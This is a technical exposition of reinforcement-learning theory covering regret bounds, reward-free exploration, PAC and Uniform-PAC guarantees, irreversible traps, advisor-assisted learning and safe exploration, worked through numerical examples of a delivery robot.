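Low regret means the agent's policies perform well on the reward its designers chose. By the value-difference identity, the model must predict that reward well along the agent's own paths, but the guarantee doesn't cover other rewards or other paths.

Suppose the reward counts deliveries and ignores near-collisions with people. The robot drops route B after 47 trips, none of which had a near-collision. At 95% confidence, those trips rule out only near-collision rates above about 6% per trip. The robot can then make a million more trips along A with zero regret, without learning anything more about B. If its operators later want the route with the fewest near-collisions, they cannot determine from the model whether that is B. Low regret also does not limit near-collisions on A. The robot may predict them accurately and keep driving there, because they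 don't affect its reward.

Sukhija, Treven and colleagues (2023), in *Optimistic Active Exploration of Dynamical Systems*, observed this difference in simulated robots. They trained H-UCRL on one task, such as making a cheetah run forward, and then used its learned model to plan for another with the same physics but a different reward, such as running backward. H-UCRL did considerably worse on the new tasks than methods that had explored without any task. The best of those methods also matched H-UCRL's final performance on the tasks H-UCRL had trained for.

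In some classes of environment, however, low regret does require an accurate model. *Statistical Learning Theory for Control* (2022) discusses linear systems, where the next state is ax + bu plus noise for state x and control u. If the controller always sets u = kx, the data determine only the sum a + bk. With k = −0.5, for example, the models a = 1, b = 1 and a = 0.75, b = 0.5 both predict 0.5x, so data from this controller cannot distinguish them. Except in special cases, some of these indistinguishable models have different best controllers. The agent then has to vary how it chooses u until it has identified a and b, even though its only objective is to minimize its own costs.

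### Exploring to learn the whole model

If designers want a model they can use for other objectives, they can have the agent explore without a reward. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) gives an algorithm for MDPs small enough to list in a table. For each state and each step of the episode, the algorithm creates an artificial reward of 1 for reaching that state at that step and 0 for everything else. It runs an ordinary optimistic algorithm on this reward and saves the policies tried. It then runs randomly chosen saved policies and estimates the transition probabilities from the resulting data.

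With enough data, the model predicts the expected return of every policy to within ε, for every reward function with values between 0 and 1 per step. The reward function can represent a safety property that nobody considered during exploration. For example, if each step in a forbidden area counts as 1 and every other step as 0, a policy's value is the expected number of steps it spends in that area, which the model predicts to within ε.

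This guarantee needs much more data than a single task does. Here are the orders of magnitude for 100 states, 4 actions, 20 steps per episode and ε = 0.2, leaving out constants and logarithms:

| Goal | Episodes | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Good policy for one known reward | SAH²/ε² | 4 million |
| Good policies for all rewards, lower bound | S²AH²/ε² | 400 million |
| Good policies for all rewards, main term of the upper bound | S²AH⁵/ε² | 3.2 trillion |

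The upper bound has another term, S⁴AH⁷/ε, which is even larger unless ε is below about one four-millionth. The extra factor of S also appears in the lower bound, so no algorithm can avoid it. When the reward is known, the agent needs only the expected value of the next state, as in UCBVI. When the reward is chosen later and could be anything, the agent needs the probabilities of all the next states, because any of them could matter.

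Even this model can be wrong about states that are hard to reach. Jin and colleagues' algorithm ignores a state if no policy reaches it with a probability of at least ε/(2SH²), which is once in 400,000 episodes in the example. This is harmless for rewards between 0 and 1. But if one accident is as bad as a thousand lost deliveries, the designers need an ε a thousand times smaller, which makes the lower bound on the number of episodes a million times larger. The algorithm also learns to reach the bottom of the stairwell as reliably as it can, because it does this for every state.

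Similar guarantees exist for larger environments with a known structure. *Reward-Free Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) covers transition probabilities that are a weighted combination of d known components. The number of episodes needed is of order H⁵d²/ε² and does not depend on the number of states. Cheng and Liang (2023), in *Improved Sample Complexity for Reward-free Reinforcement Learning under Low-rank MDPs*, prove that the problem is strictly harder when the agent must also learn the components, but their algorithm still obtains both an accurate model and near-optimal policies.

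For continuous systems such as robots, Sukhija and colleagues developed OPAX, which replaces the task reward with one based on the model's epistemic uncertainty. At each step, the agent receives a reward of log(1 + σ²/σ₀²) for each coordinate of the state, where σ is the model's uncertainty about that coordinate and σ₀ is the size of the noise. Like H-UCRL, OPAX plans optimistically, choosing the path on which the agent could learn the most.

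For suitable Gaussian process models, OPAX provably reduces the model's uncertainty, σ, to zero at every state and action that some policy can reach. With Gaussian noise, the bound on σ falls roughly like 1/√K, where K is the number of episodes, but with more general noise the bound can grow exponentially with the length of an episode. The proof assumes that the model's error bars contain the true dynamics, so a falling σ is good evidence of accuracy only if the model is calibrated. In experiments with neural networks, which the Gaussian process theorem doesn't cover, OPAX matched the best competing method on tasks where a robot arm had to pick up and place, throw or flip blocks.

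An agent can also pursue reward and knowledge together. In *SOMBRL*, Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) add the model's uncertainty to the task reward with an adjustable weight. A weight of zero gives greedy planning, and a very large weight gives pure exploration. They prove sublinear regret for an intermediate weight that grows with the complexity of the dynamics.

Pure exploration leads to high regret if the agent's reward counts from the start. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and an agent explores for K₀ episodes and then follows the best policy under its model. It can lose up to 1 in each exploratory episode and an amount of order 1/√K₀ in each later one, so its total loss over K episodes can be of order K₀ + K/√K₀. This bound is smallest when K₀ is proportional to K^(2/3), which makes the regret bound proportional to K^(2/3) as well. For a million episodes, K^(2/3) is 10,000,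 while √K is 1,000.

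## How many bad episodes does a regret bound allow?

A bound on total regret limits the number of bad episodes, because each one adds to the total. But the same total can come from many small losses or a few large ones, so regret alone does not determine how many episodes were bad. In many practical runs, the limit on bad episodes is also larger than the number of episodes.

### From regret to a count

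An episode is *ε-bad* if its policy's expected return is more than ε below the optimum. If the regret after K episodes is at most R, at most R/ε of them can be ε-bad, since each ε-bad episode adds more than ε to the regret.

A lower bound on regret similarly gives a minimum number of bad episodes. Suppose the regret over K episodes is at least R and no episode can lose more than H, which is true when each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. If N episodes are ε-bad, they lose at most HN together, and the others lose at most εK. So R ≤ HN + εK, which gives N ≥ (R − εK)/H.

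The maximum and minimum numbers of bad episodes consistent with a given regret can be far apart. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, so that an episode can lose at most 1 instead of H, and an agent has a regret of 50,000 after a million episodes. As many as 500,000 episodes may have been 0.1-bad, or none if the agent lost 0.05 every time. For ε = 0.01, the minimum is about 40,000.

If the regret bound is 50√K, at most 500√K of the K episodes can be 0.1-bad. This limit is no smaller than K for the first 250,000 episodes, so it rules out nothing until after that. In general, a regret bound of c√K limits the number of ε-bad episodes only after (c/ε)² episodes, so making ε ten times smaller makes this threshold a hundred times larger.

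The bound also does not determine when the failures happen. An agent could follow the optimal policy for 950,000 episodes and then fail completely in the next 50,000 without its regret ever exceeding 50√K.

### The wait before UCRL2's bound is informative

In the earlier example with 20 states, 4 actions, a diameter of 10 and δ = 0.05, UCRL2's regret bound is uninformative for about 4.7 billion steps, or about 150 years at one step per second. A corollary by Jaksch and colleagues guarantees an average loss of at most 0.1 per step after about 1.1 trillion steps.

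They also count bad steps directly. Let L be the number of steps that UCRL2 spends in epochs with an average loss of more than ε per step. The total loss in these epochs is more than εL. The regret proof also works for these epochs alone, and it limits their loss to 34DS√(LA ln(T/δ)). Combining the two gives

L ≤ 34²·D²S²A·ln(T/δ)/ε²,

with probability at least 1 − 3δ. This limit grows with the logarithm of T, whereas dividing the regret bound by ε gives a limit that grows roughly like √T. In the example with ε = 0.1, the direct count allows 57% of the first trillion steps to fall in bad epochs, but only 6% of the first ten trillion. Dividing the regret bound by ε would still allow 25% of the first ten trillion.

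Algorithms usually do far better in practice than the worst-case bounds guarantee. In *Non-Asymptotic Gap-Dependent Regret Bounds for Tabular MDPs*, Simchowitz and Jamieson (2019) call these bounds overly pessimistic because they ignore structure that makes most problems easier. However, an algorithm can learn very slowly if it uses the exact settings its proof requires. In *Unifying PAC and Regret*, Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017) ran several algorithms for ten million episodes on small random MDPs. Three of the algorithms wait for a set amount of data before updating their policy. They would not have made any updates, even with only five states, if they had used the waiting times their guarantees require. Dann et al. shortened the waits by a factor of a thousand for two of them and a million for the third, which voided the guarantees.

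### Failures that no algorithm can avoid

The limits above show how many failures a guarantee permits, but an agent may have far fewer. A lower bound means that for every algorithm there is some environment in which it loses at least the stated amount, though that environment can differ between algorithms. An agent that happens to start with the right policy for its environment has no regret there, but it does badly in another environment that looks the same at first.

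Jaksch and colleagues build their hard environments from about S/2 copies of a pair of states, one with a reward of 0 per step and one with a reward of 1. Every action in the zero-reward state leads to the other state with probability 4/D, except that one action in one of the copies has a slightly higher probability. To detect that a small probability p is higher by x, an agent needs on the order of p/x² trials, and there are about SA/4 candidate actions to test. The proof sets x so low that the agent cannot test them all in T steps and keeps missing the extra reward. If S and A are at least 10 and the diameter D and the number of steps T are large enough, the expected regret is at least 0.015√(DSAT).

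With 10 states, 10 actions and a diameter of 20, the lower bound on regret is about 671,000 over a trillion steps. UCRL2's upper bound is 119 billion, about 177,000 times as large. The worst-case regret of UCRL2 lies between the two.

In the episodic setting, the lower bound depends on whether the transition probabilities can change from step to step within an episode. If they can, there are in effect HS states to learn about instead of S, as Ghavamzadeh and colleagues explain.

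| Setting | Order of regret, in steps | Order of regret, in episodes |
|---|---|---|
| No episodes, diameter D | √(DSAT) | – |
| Episodes, same transitions at every step | √(HSAT) | H√(SAK) |
| Episodes, transitions differ by step | H√(SAT) | √(H³SAK) |

Belomestny and colleagues report that several recent algorithms match the last of these. *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) gives a complete proof of it, with a constant of 1/(48√6), or about 1/118. In the paper's hard environment, the agent starts in a waiting state and chooses when to leave. It then moves through a tree of states to one of many leaves and chooses an action there. The action leads either to a good state, which gives a reward of 1 per step for the last part of the episode, or to a bad state, which gives no reward. The chance of reaching the good state is one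 half for every combination of departure time, leaf and action except one, for which it is slightly higher.

With 24 states, 4 actions and 21 steps, there are 448 combinations. For a run of a million episodes, the proof raises the chance for the right combination by about 0.0075. For any algorithm, there is at least one of the 448 possible environments in which it misses the right combination in about half of the episodes on average. Each miss lowers the return by only 0.08 from the optimal 5.6.

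Larger failures are also unavoidable, but fewer, because an agent can detect a larger difference sooner. Darwiche Domingues and colleagues consider algorithms that follow a deterministic policy in each episode and guarantee, with probability 1 − δ, a limit on the number of ε-bad episodes. For each such algorithm, there is an environment where that number exceeds about H³SA ln(1/δ)/(6912ε²) with probability greater than δ. For the same sizes and δ = 0.05, no such algorithm can guarantee fewer than about 38,500 episodes that lose more than 0.1, or fewer than about 500 that lose more than 0.875.

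### Few severe mistakes or many small ones

Dann and colleagues point out that in medicine it matters whether a given regret comes from a few severe complications or many minor side effects. Regret doesn't distinguish between them, and the bound of 50√K allows severe failures to continue forever. Suppose an agent follows the optimal policy except in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, where it loses the maximum of 1. Its regret after K episodes is at most √K, a fiftieth of the bound.

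Standard algorithms do something similar. The margins in UCRL2 and UCBVI widen slowly, so the agent eventually retries every action, however bad it has been.

The traditional alternative is a *PAC* bound, short for "probably approximately correct". It fixes one ε in advance and guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the total number of ε-bad episodes stays below a limit that doesn't depend on K. The limit must be polynomial in S, A, H, 1/ε and ln(1/δ). A PAC bound has the opposite weakness, because it ignores losses smaller than ε. An agent that loses 0.05 in every episode satisfies the bound for ε = 0.1, but its regret grows in proportion to K. Many PAC algorithms behave like this because they stop learning once their policy is good enough.

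If the limit on bad episodes is C/ε², the agent may lose up to CH/ε² in those episodes and up to εK in the others. The best choice of ε for a given K gives a regret bound of order K^(2/3), compared with √K for optimistic algorithms.

Dann and colleagues prove that no algorithm can combine a PAC bound for small enough ε with sublinear *expected* regret in every environment. Suppose that each trip earns a reward of 0 or 1, that the average reward is 0.5 on route A and 0.4 on route B, and that the robot has some chance of taking B at most 100 times ever. If B's average were 0.6 instead, each outcome of a trip on B would still be at least two-thirds as likely as before, so the robot could see the same results and give up on B in the same way. The probability of this would be at least (2/3)^100 times what it was, or about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ times. That probability is tiny, but it doesn't shrink with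 time, so the expected regret would grow in proportion to K. To avoid this, the robot must keep returning to B even when B is worse.

### Limiting mistakes of every size at once

Regret bounds that hold with probability 1 − δ avoid this conflict because they allow the robot to give up on the better route in a small fraction of runs. Dann and colleagues use the same allowance to define *Uniform-PAC*, which requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of ε-bad episodes stays below a polynomial limit for every ε simultaneously. When this holds, the agent's policies converge to the optimum, because only finitely many episodes are ε-bad for each ε > 0.

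A strong enough Uniform-PAC bound also implies a √K regret bound. Suppose at most C/ε² episodes are ε-bad for every ε. If we rank the episodes by their loss, the nth worst can lose at most √(C/n), since otherwise there would be too many episodes above that level. Adding up √(C/n) for n from 1 to K gives less than 2√(CK). With C = 625, this is the familiar 50√K, but the guarantee on bad episodes is much stronger:

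| Episodes K | 0.1-bad, from regret 50√K | 0.1-bad, Uniform-PAC | 0.5-bad, from regret 50√K | 0.5-bad, Uniform-PAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 500,000 | 62,500 | 100,000 | 2,500 |
| 100 million | 5 million | 62,500 | 1 million | 2,500 |
| 10 billion | 50 million | 62,500 | 10 million | 2,500 |

Even this guarantee doesn't fix when the bad episodes occur, and the last of the 2,500 severe failures could come very late.

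Dann and colleagues' algorithm UBEV was the first with a Uniform-PAC guarantee. Like UCBVI, it adds a margin to the estimated value of each action, and it makes a new plan after every episode. If the agent has taken an action n times in a given state at a given step of the episode, the margin for the reward is

φ = √( [2 ln ln n + ln(18SAH/δ)] / n ),

with ln ln n replaced by 0 for n below 3. The margin for the value of the next state is φ times the number of steps left.

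UBEV needs the double logarithm because it never stops learning, so its margins have to hold for infinitely many values of n. According to the *law of the iterated logarithm*, the average of n fair coin flips strays from one half by about √(ln ln n / 2n) infinitely often. An interval whose width is a constant divided by √n will therefore eventually fail. UCRL2's margins avoid this by growing with the elapsed time, but that growth also makes the agent keep returning to bad actions forever. UBEV's margin depends only on n, so it stays the same while an action goes untried. The double logarithm also grows very slowly, from 1.9 at a thousand trials to 3.0 at a billion.

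In the earlier example where route A returns 0.5 and B returns 0.3, a robot with UBEV's margin would take B 250 times and then never take it again, assuming B's observed average is always 0.3. The interval that holds for only one n at a time needed 47 trips.

When ε is below 1/(S²A), UBEV's limit on ε-bad episodes is of order SAH⁴/ε², within a factor of H and logarithms of the lower bound. With 10 states and 4 actions, that threshold is 0.0025. For the same numbers of states and actions, episodes of 20 steps and ε = 0.1, which is above the threshold, the limit is about 6.4 billion episodes, leaving out constants and logarithms. The limit doesn't grow with the length of the run, but it is useful only for very long runs. In Dann and colleagues' experiments, UBEV learned much faster than a version of UCBVI that differed essentially only in how its margins shrink.

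### When the best action is clearly better

If every wrong action is clearly worse than the best one, an agent can rule each out after a limited number of trials. The *gap* of an action in a state is the return lost by taking it once and acting optimally afterwards. Simchowitz and Jamieson prove that the regret of an optimistic algorithm, StrongEuler, grows only with the logarithm of T when the gaps are fixed. Their proof uses the fact that once the agent's confidence margins are small enough compared with the smallest gap, they can no longer make a wrong action look best, so only earlier visits can add to the regret from wrong actions.

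The main term of the bound is H³ ln T times the sum of 1/gap over all suboptimal actions. When the number of episodes K grows from a million to a trillion, ln K doubles, so a regret bound proportional to ln K allows twice as many ε-bad episodes. With a bound of order √K, the number allowed would grow by a factor of a thousand.

The bound has two further terms. One is proportional to 1 over the smallest gap anywhere in the MDP, so a single near-tie between actions can make it very large. Simchowitz and Jamieson prove that recent optimistic algorithms, including their own, can't avoid a term of this kind. However, StrongEuler's regret also obeys the √(HSAT) bound, which limits the regret even when this term is very large. The other term covers the start of learning and barely depends on the gaps. For 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps per episode, again ignoring constants and logarithms, it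 exceeds the maximum possible loss for about the first 6.4 million episodes.

Regret also depends on how random the returns are. *Sharp Gap-Dependent Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Tabular MDPs* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound that depends on how much the return varies once the agent has reached a particular state. It also shows that this dependence is necessary even if the return hardly varies across all episodes taken together. An unpredictable part of the environment can therefore cause high regret even if the agent rarely visits it.

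*Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* proves that the logarithm is unavoidable in *linear MDPs*, where the transition probabilities are a linear function of d known features. For any algorithm, there is a linear MDP where its expected regret is at least of order dH³ ln K divided by the smallest gap. Since the regret in one episode is at most H, the expected number of suboptimal episodes is at least this regret divided by H. For a broad class of algorithms that keep their uncertainty bonuses active throughout learning, the paper proves a lower bound on regret of order d²H³ divided by the smallest gap. It leaves open whether other algorithms can avoid the extra factor of d.

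### How likely is a very bad run?

A regret bound with δ = 0.05 does not limit regret in the worst 5% of runs. Dann and colleagues give the extreme example of an agent that follows a bad policy forever with probability δ and the optimal policy otherwise. This agent satisfies the bound, but its expected regret grows in proportion to K.

*Tail Distribution of Regret in Optimistic Reinforcement Learning* (Khodadadian and Moharrami, 2025) instead bounds the probability that regret exceeds x, for every x above a baseline. Any such bound also limits the probability of more than x/ε ε-bad episodes, since a run with that many has regret above x. The paper studies a version of UCBVI with much larger bonuses, which contain K^α instead of the usual logarithm of K, for an α between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses.

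Above the baseline, the probability bound at first falls roughly like exp(−x²/(H³K)), about as fast as the tail of a normal distribution. Once x reaches the order of K^((1+α)/2), the bound levels off at around exp(−K^α), so the same bound applies to runs that fail in every episode. This is far smaller than the 1/x probabilities that Fan and Glynn found for bandit algorithms that minimize expected regret.

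Making the worst runs less likely requires more exploration in ordinary runs. The baseline and the bound on expected regret then grow like K^α instead of the logarithm of K. With α = 0.5, for example, the worst runs have a probability of order exp(−√K), but expected regret is of order √K.

The constants are again very large. For 10 states, 4 actions, 20 steps, a smallest gap of 0.1 and α = 0.5, with the remaining bonus parameter set to 1, the baseline exceeds the maximum possible regret until about 420 trillion episodes, so the theorem gives no information about bad runs before then.

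## What happens to the guarantees when a mistake cannot be undone?

The proof of a regret bound assumes that a robot that falls down the stairwell will soon be back at work, so the fall counts as a limited loss. If the robot can't get out, it loses reward at every later step, and its regret grows in proportion to time. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) calls such a state a *trap*.

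### Where the proofs assume recovery

UCRL2's regret bound is proportional to the diameter, the largest average number of steps needed to get from one state to another. Suppose the robot gets out of the stairwell only when a passer-by carries it up, which happens after a million steps on average. With 20 states, 4 actions and δ = 0.05, the bound is then uninformative for about the first 9 × 10¹⁹ steps. If nobody ever comes by, the diameter is infinite and there is no bound.

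PSRL and H-UCRL don't need a finite diameter because the system is reset for every episode. In H-UCRL, Curi and colleagues reset it to a known state. A robot that falls can therefore lose at most one episode's return, and the time someone takes to retrieve it isn't counted. The limits on bad episodes in the previous section depend on the same assumption.

Some authors avoid resets by redefining regret. In each episode, they compare the agent with the best policy starting from the agent's current state. At the bottom of the stairwell all policies earn nothing, so a robot that fell on its first day has no regret from the second day on. As Kosoy points out, an agent can enter a trap and still have sublinear regret in this sense.

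### Why some such assumption is necessary

Suppose the robot runs for T steps without resets. It can stay in an aisle where it earns 0.5 per step, or go through a door it has never opened. In one possible environment, the door leads to an aisle where the robot earns 1 per step forever. In the other, it leads to a pit where the robot earns 0 forever.

What the robot observes in the first aisle doesn't depend on what is behind the door, so the probability q that it goes through the door in the first T/2 steps is the same in both environments. If there is a pit, going through that early adds at least 0.5 to the regret in each of the remaining T/2 steps, so the expected regret is at least qT/4. If there is a better aisle, waiting that long adds at least T/4, so the expected regret is at least (1 − q)T/4. The two expected regrets add up to at least T/4, so at least one of them is at least T/8.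 This lower bound is 1,250 for 10,000 steps, and it grows in proportion to T for every algorithm.

An optimistic robot goes through the door at once, because the door is worth 1 under the best model in its confidence set and the aisle only 0.5. If there is a pit behind the door, a single visit corrects the model, but the robot can no longer use the correction. A robot that never opens the door avoids the pit, but it loses just as much if there is a better aisle behind the door. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. To solve it, the robot must learn about the door without going through it.

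Practical algorithms have the same difficulty. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) tested algorithms designed to learn without resets or to stay safe while learning. As the simulated hazard became harder to reverse, all of them got trapped more often, while ordinary algorithms with resets kept learning. Some of the algorithms learn a second policy for bringing the robot back. These policies worked when the mistake was easy to reverse but failed when the hazard's pull exceeded the force of the robot's motors.

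### Unreachable states and traps

The diameter can also be infinite even when every mistake can be undone, because the table may list states that the agent can never reach. In a standard taxi simulation, for example, the states are all combinations of taxi position, passenger position and destination, and 100 of the 500 combinations can't occur. Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric ran UCRL on this task in *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018), and its regret grew in proportion to T.

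The cause is optimism about places the taxi has never been. UCRL assigns them the maximum reward, and its confidence set always allows some small probability of reaching them. However small that probability is, the taxi in the optimistic model eventually arrives and collects the maximum reward from then on. Because the agent maximizes its long-run average reward, it keeps trying to reach them.

Fruit and colleagues' algorithm, TUCRL, stops treating new states as possible outcomes of an action once it has taken that action more than about √(t/SA) times, where t is the number of steps so far. With 20 states and 4 actions, this threshold is 112 after a million steps and 1,118 after 100 million. Because the threshold rises, the agent occasionally tries the action again, in case it ruled out new states too early. The main term of TUCRL's regret bound is of order D√(ΓSAT), where D, Γ and S now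 refer only to the states that the agent can reach.

TUCRL's theorem assumes that the agent can return to its starting state from every state it can reach, although the paper's abstract claims efficient learning in any finite MDP. The guarantee therefore still holds if a robot's map includes a sealed room it can't enter, but it doesn't cover a robot that could fall into a pit and be unable to get out.

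When some states may be unreachable, keeping regret low can greatly delay the discovery of states that are reachable. Suppose the robot can earn 0.5 per step, or press a button that earns nothing and calls a lift with probability p. Upstairs it would earn 1 per step. If the lift is broken, so that p = 0, each press adds 0.5 to the robot's regret, so a robot whose regret grows only like ln T can press the button only about ln T times. But if p = 1/100, it needs about 100 presses to find out that the lift works. At ln T presses in T steps, that takes e¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁴³, steps. At √T presses in T steps, it takes about 10,000 steps.

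Fruit and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this choice. If an algorithm's regret grows only like a power of ln T when the lift is broken, the time it needs to find a working lift can't be bounded by any power of 1/p. They argue that an algorithm should accept √T regret, as TUCRL does. An algorithm can do better if it knows in advance how much the values of different states can differ.

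### Asking for help

In Kosoy's setting, the agent can let an advisor act in its place at any step and observe what the advisor does. The advisor must never enter a trap and must take the best long-term action with at least some minimum probability. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor's behavior.

The agent chooses its policies much as PSRL does, but before each action it checks whether the advisor would sometimes take that action under every hypothesis the agent hasn't ruled out. If so, the action is safe, because the advisor never enters traps. Otherwise, the agent lets the advisor act.

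The robot's hypotheses differ about what is behind the unopened door, so it leaves the decision to the advisor. If the advisor goes through, the robot can rule out the pit. Suppose the advisor would go through 10% of the time if there were a better aisle. After 44 refusals, a robot that initially considered the two environments equally likely gives the better aisle a probability of less than 1%.

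For an agent that plans about T steps ahead, the regret is of order T^(3/4), and the advisor must act on the order of T^(1/4) times. For a million steps, these are about 32,000 and 32, ignoring other factors. One such factor is the number of hypotheses raised to the power 1.5. With 100 hypotheses, it makes the regret bound larger than the maximum possible loss until the agent plans about a trillion steps ahead. The agent also discards hypotheses that have become improbable, so it has a small chance of discarding the true one and then entering a trap.

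*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) drops the list of hypotheses and, at first, the reward. The agent's payoff at each step is its probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The product of these payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe throughout the run. The agent can ask a mentor what to do, and its regret is the mentor's product minus its own.

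Sublinear regret would be far too weak a goal here. The table shows the chance of a run without catastrophe when the risk at each step depends on the planned length T:

| Risk per step | Total over the run | No catastrophe in 10,000 steps | No catastrophe in a million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√T | √T | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁴³⁵ |
| 1/T | 1 | 37% | 37% |
| 1/T^1.5 | 1/√T | 99% | 99.9% |

As runs get longer, the average risk tends to zero in all three rows. Plaut, Zhu and Russell require the total risk to tend to zero, which happens only in the last row.

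They assume that the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. More precisely, if two situations are a distance x apart, using the mentor's action from one in the other changes the risk by at most Lx, for some constant L. Even so, they prove that in general an agent either keeps asking forever or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in some environment where the mentor could have avoided it with certainty. An agent can avoid both outcomes if we also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough for a standard online learner to predict with few mistakes.

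The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues shows how to turn any such learner into a cautious agent. The learner predicts the mentor's action, and the agent follows the prediction only if the mentor has already taken that action in a sufficiently similar state. Otherwise, the agent asks the mentor. A wrong prediction then adds little risk, because the same action was right in a similar state. If one number describes the state and the agent runs for T steps, the algorithm counts states within 1/√T of each other as similar and makes on the order of T^(1/4) wrong predictions. For 10,000 steps, that is about 10 mistakes that each add a risk of about 0.01, for a total of about 0.1. The total risk shrinks like T^(−1/4) as T grows.

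The same agent also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. A mistake that can't be undone may cost the reward of all T steps, so a total risk of T^(−1/4) translates into regret of order T^(3/4). The number of questions is of the same order, but both grow quickly with the number of dimensions needed to describe a state:

| Dimensions | Order of questions and regret | For a million steps | Steps until this is 10% of T |
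|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T^(3/4) | 32,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | T^(5/6) | 100,000 | 1 million |
| 10 | T^(21/22) | 534,000 | 10²² |

The agent also needs an exact measure of how similar two states are. Plaut and colleagues compare this to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built, and write that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They measure regret against the mentor, who may be far from optimal, whereas Kosoy's agent can outperform its advisor.

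### Starting from a safe policy

An agent without an advisor can start from behavior known to be safe and extend it step by step. It then has to be pessimistic about safety, accepting a plan only if the plan is safe under every model in the confidence set.

*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) applies this to individual states. Suppose a robot must stay at least 0.5 meters from any drop, and its data show that it is at least 0.8 meters from the nearest one. Moving 0.3 meters can reduce this distance by at most 0.3 meters, so every position within that range is safe. The robot can go there, measure again and extend the safe area. If the starting area is safe and the confidence intervals are correct, each extension is safe too. The robot therefore never enters an unsafe state during the run, with probability at least 1 − δ.

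*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) extends H-UCRL in a similar way, but defines safety for whole policies. A policy is safe if its expected cost per episode, such as the number of collisions, is at most a limit d. In the first phase, the agent ignores reward and explores where its model is uncertain, as OPAX does, but uses only policies it can show are safe. This set grows as the model improves. In the second phase, the agent maximizes reward over the policies in the set. The first phase is necessary because the best policy may lie outside the initial safe set, and an agent that pursued only reward might never be able to show that it is safe.

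The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy in every episode meets the cost limit. It also guarantees that, after finitely many episodes, the agent finds a policy that is nearly optimal among those it can reach through such safe extensions. ActSafe thus avoids the impossibility argument, because failing to reach a better aisle behind the door doesn't count as a loss if the robot can't establish that the door is safe. The theorem assumes smooth dynamics and costs, a calibrated model and at least one policy known to be safe from the start. Doubling the length of an episode multiplies the required number of episodes by at least 64.

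The cost limit applies to each episode separately, and each episode starts with a reset. With d = 0.01 and a cost of 1 per crash, the guarantee allows an average of 10,000 crashes in a million episodes. To keep the chance of even one crash in a million episodes below 1%, the designers could set d to 10⁻⁸, but they would then need a starting policy at least that safe.

In experiments with Gaussian process models of a pendulum and a pole on a cart, ActSafe explored for ten episodes without violating the safety constraints. OPAX and a version of ActSafe without pessimism violated them, but later reached higher rewards. Other experiments used neural networks to control a simulated robot from camera images. An untrained network can't identify a safe policy, so the agent first collected 200,000 steps of data with no penalty for unsafe behavior. After that, ActSafe violated the constraints much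 less than the competing methods. However, if the environment had contained a trap, the agent could have entered it during those 200,000 steps.

More recent methods make pessimism easier to compute or the starting policy easier to obtain. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, enforce the constraint in a finite number of sampled models instead of all plausible ones. They prove safety under regularity conditions and test the method on a real robot. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) trains a pessimistic starting policy on existing data. Its algorithm then improved on that policy on real hardware while satisfying the constraint.

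In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) train a filter that changes the robot's actions to avoid both failures and regions where the model is uncertain. The filter has to look ahead, because a robot rolling too fast toward the stairs will fall whatever it does next. In two simulated tasks, their method had at least a hundred times fewer failures during training than established safe methods. It needs some initial data, and it is safe only to the extent that the model is accurate wherever its estimated uncertainty is low.

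### Planners that predict only the average outcome

An agent can also enter a trap that its training data cover well. Suppose a robot can reach its goal in 10 steps by crossing ice or in 20 steps by going around. The ice breaks half the time, and the robot is then stuck until the episode ends after 50 steps. Crossing takes 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30 steps on average, so the detour is better. But many world models are trained to minimize squared error, so they predict the average of the possible outcomes. Here the average is a point between the far side of the ice and the water, and a planner that uses only this point doesn't account for the robot falling in.

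*Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (Chowdhury, Sakib et al., 2026) proves that no planner can make up for this if all it knows about the dynamics is the average next state. The proof uses a second environment in which crossing always leads to that average point and then safely to the goal. The planner receives the same predictions in both environments, so it is equally likely to cross in both. Crossing loses 10 steps on average where the ice can break, and the detour loses 10 where it can't, so the planner's expected losses in the two environments add up to at least 10 steps. In general, if the episode lasts L steps, crossing takes C steps and the ice breaks with probability p, the losses add up to at least p(L − C)/2, rounded down. More data, more search and more frequent replanning don't help. UCRL2 avoids the problem because it estimates the probability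 of each next state separately.

Chowdhury and colleagues' planner, CoLaP, samples eight possible futures for each plan and averages the estimated time to the goal. The estimate is asymmetric because falling through the ice takes one step but climbing out is impossible. CoLaP learns the asymmetry from training episodes in which agents fell and never recovered, so it needs data from past failures.

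On four tasks with irreversible hazards, a planner that used one predicted future and the ordinary distance to the goal succeeded 55% of the time. Sampling several futures alone raised this to 62%, and replacing the distance with the time to the goal alone raised it to 68%. Doing both raised it to 89%, because the planner has to both predict a fall and account for its effect on the time to the goal. Giving a planner with one predicted future 20 to 22 times as many candidate plans improved its success on only one of the four tasks.

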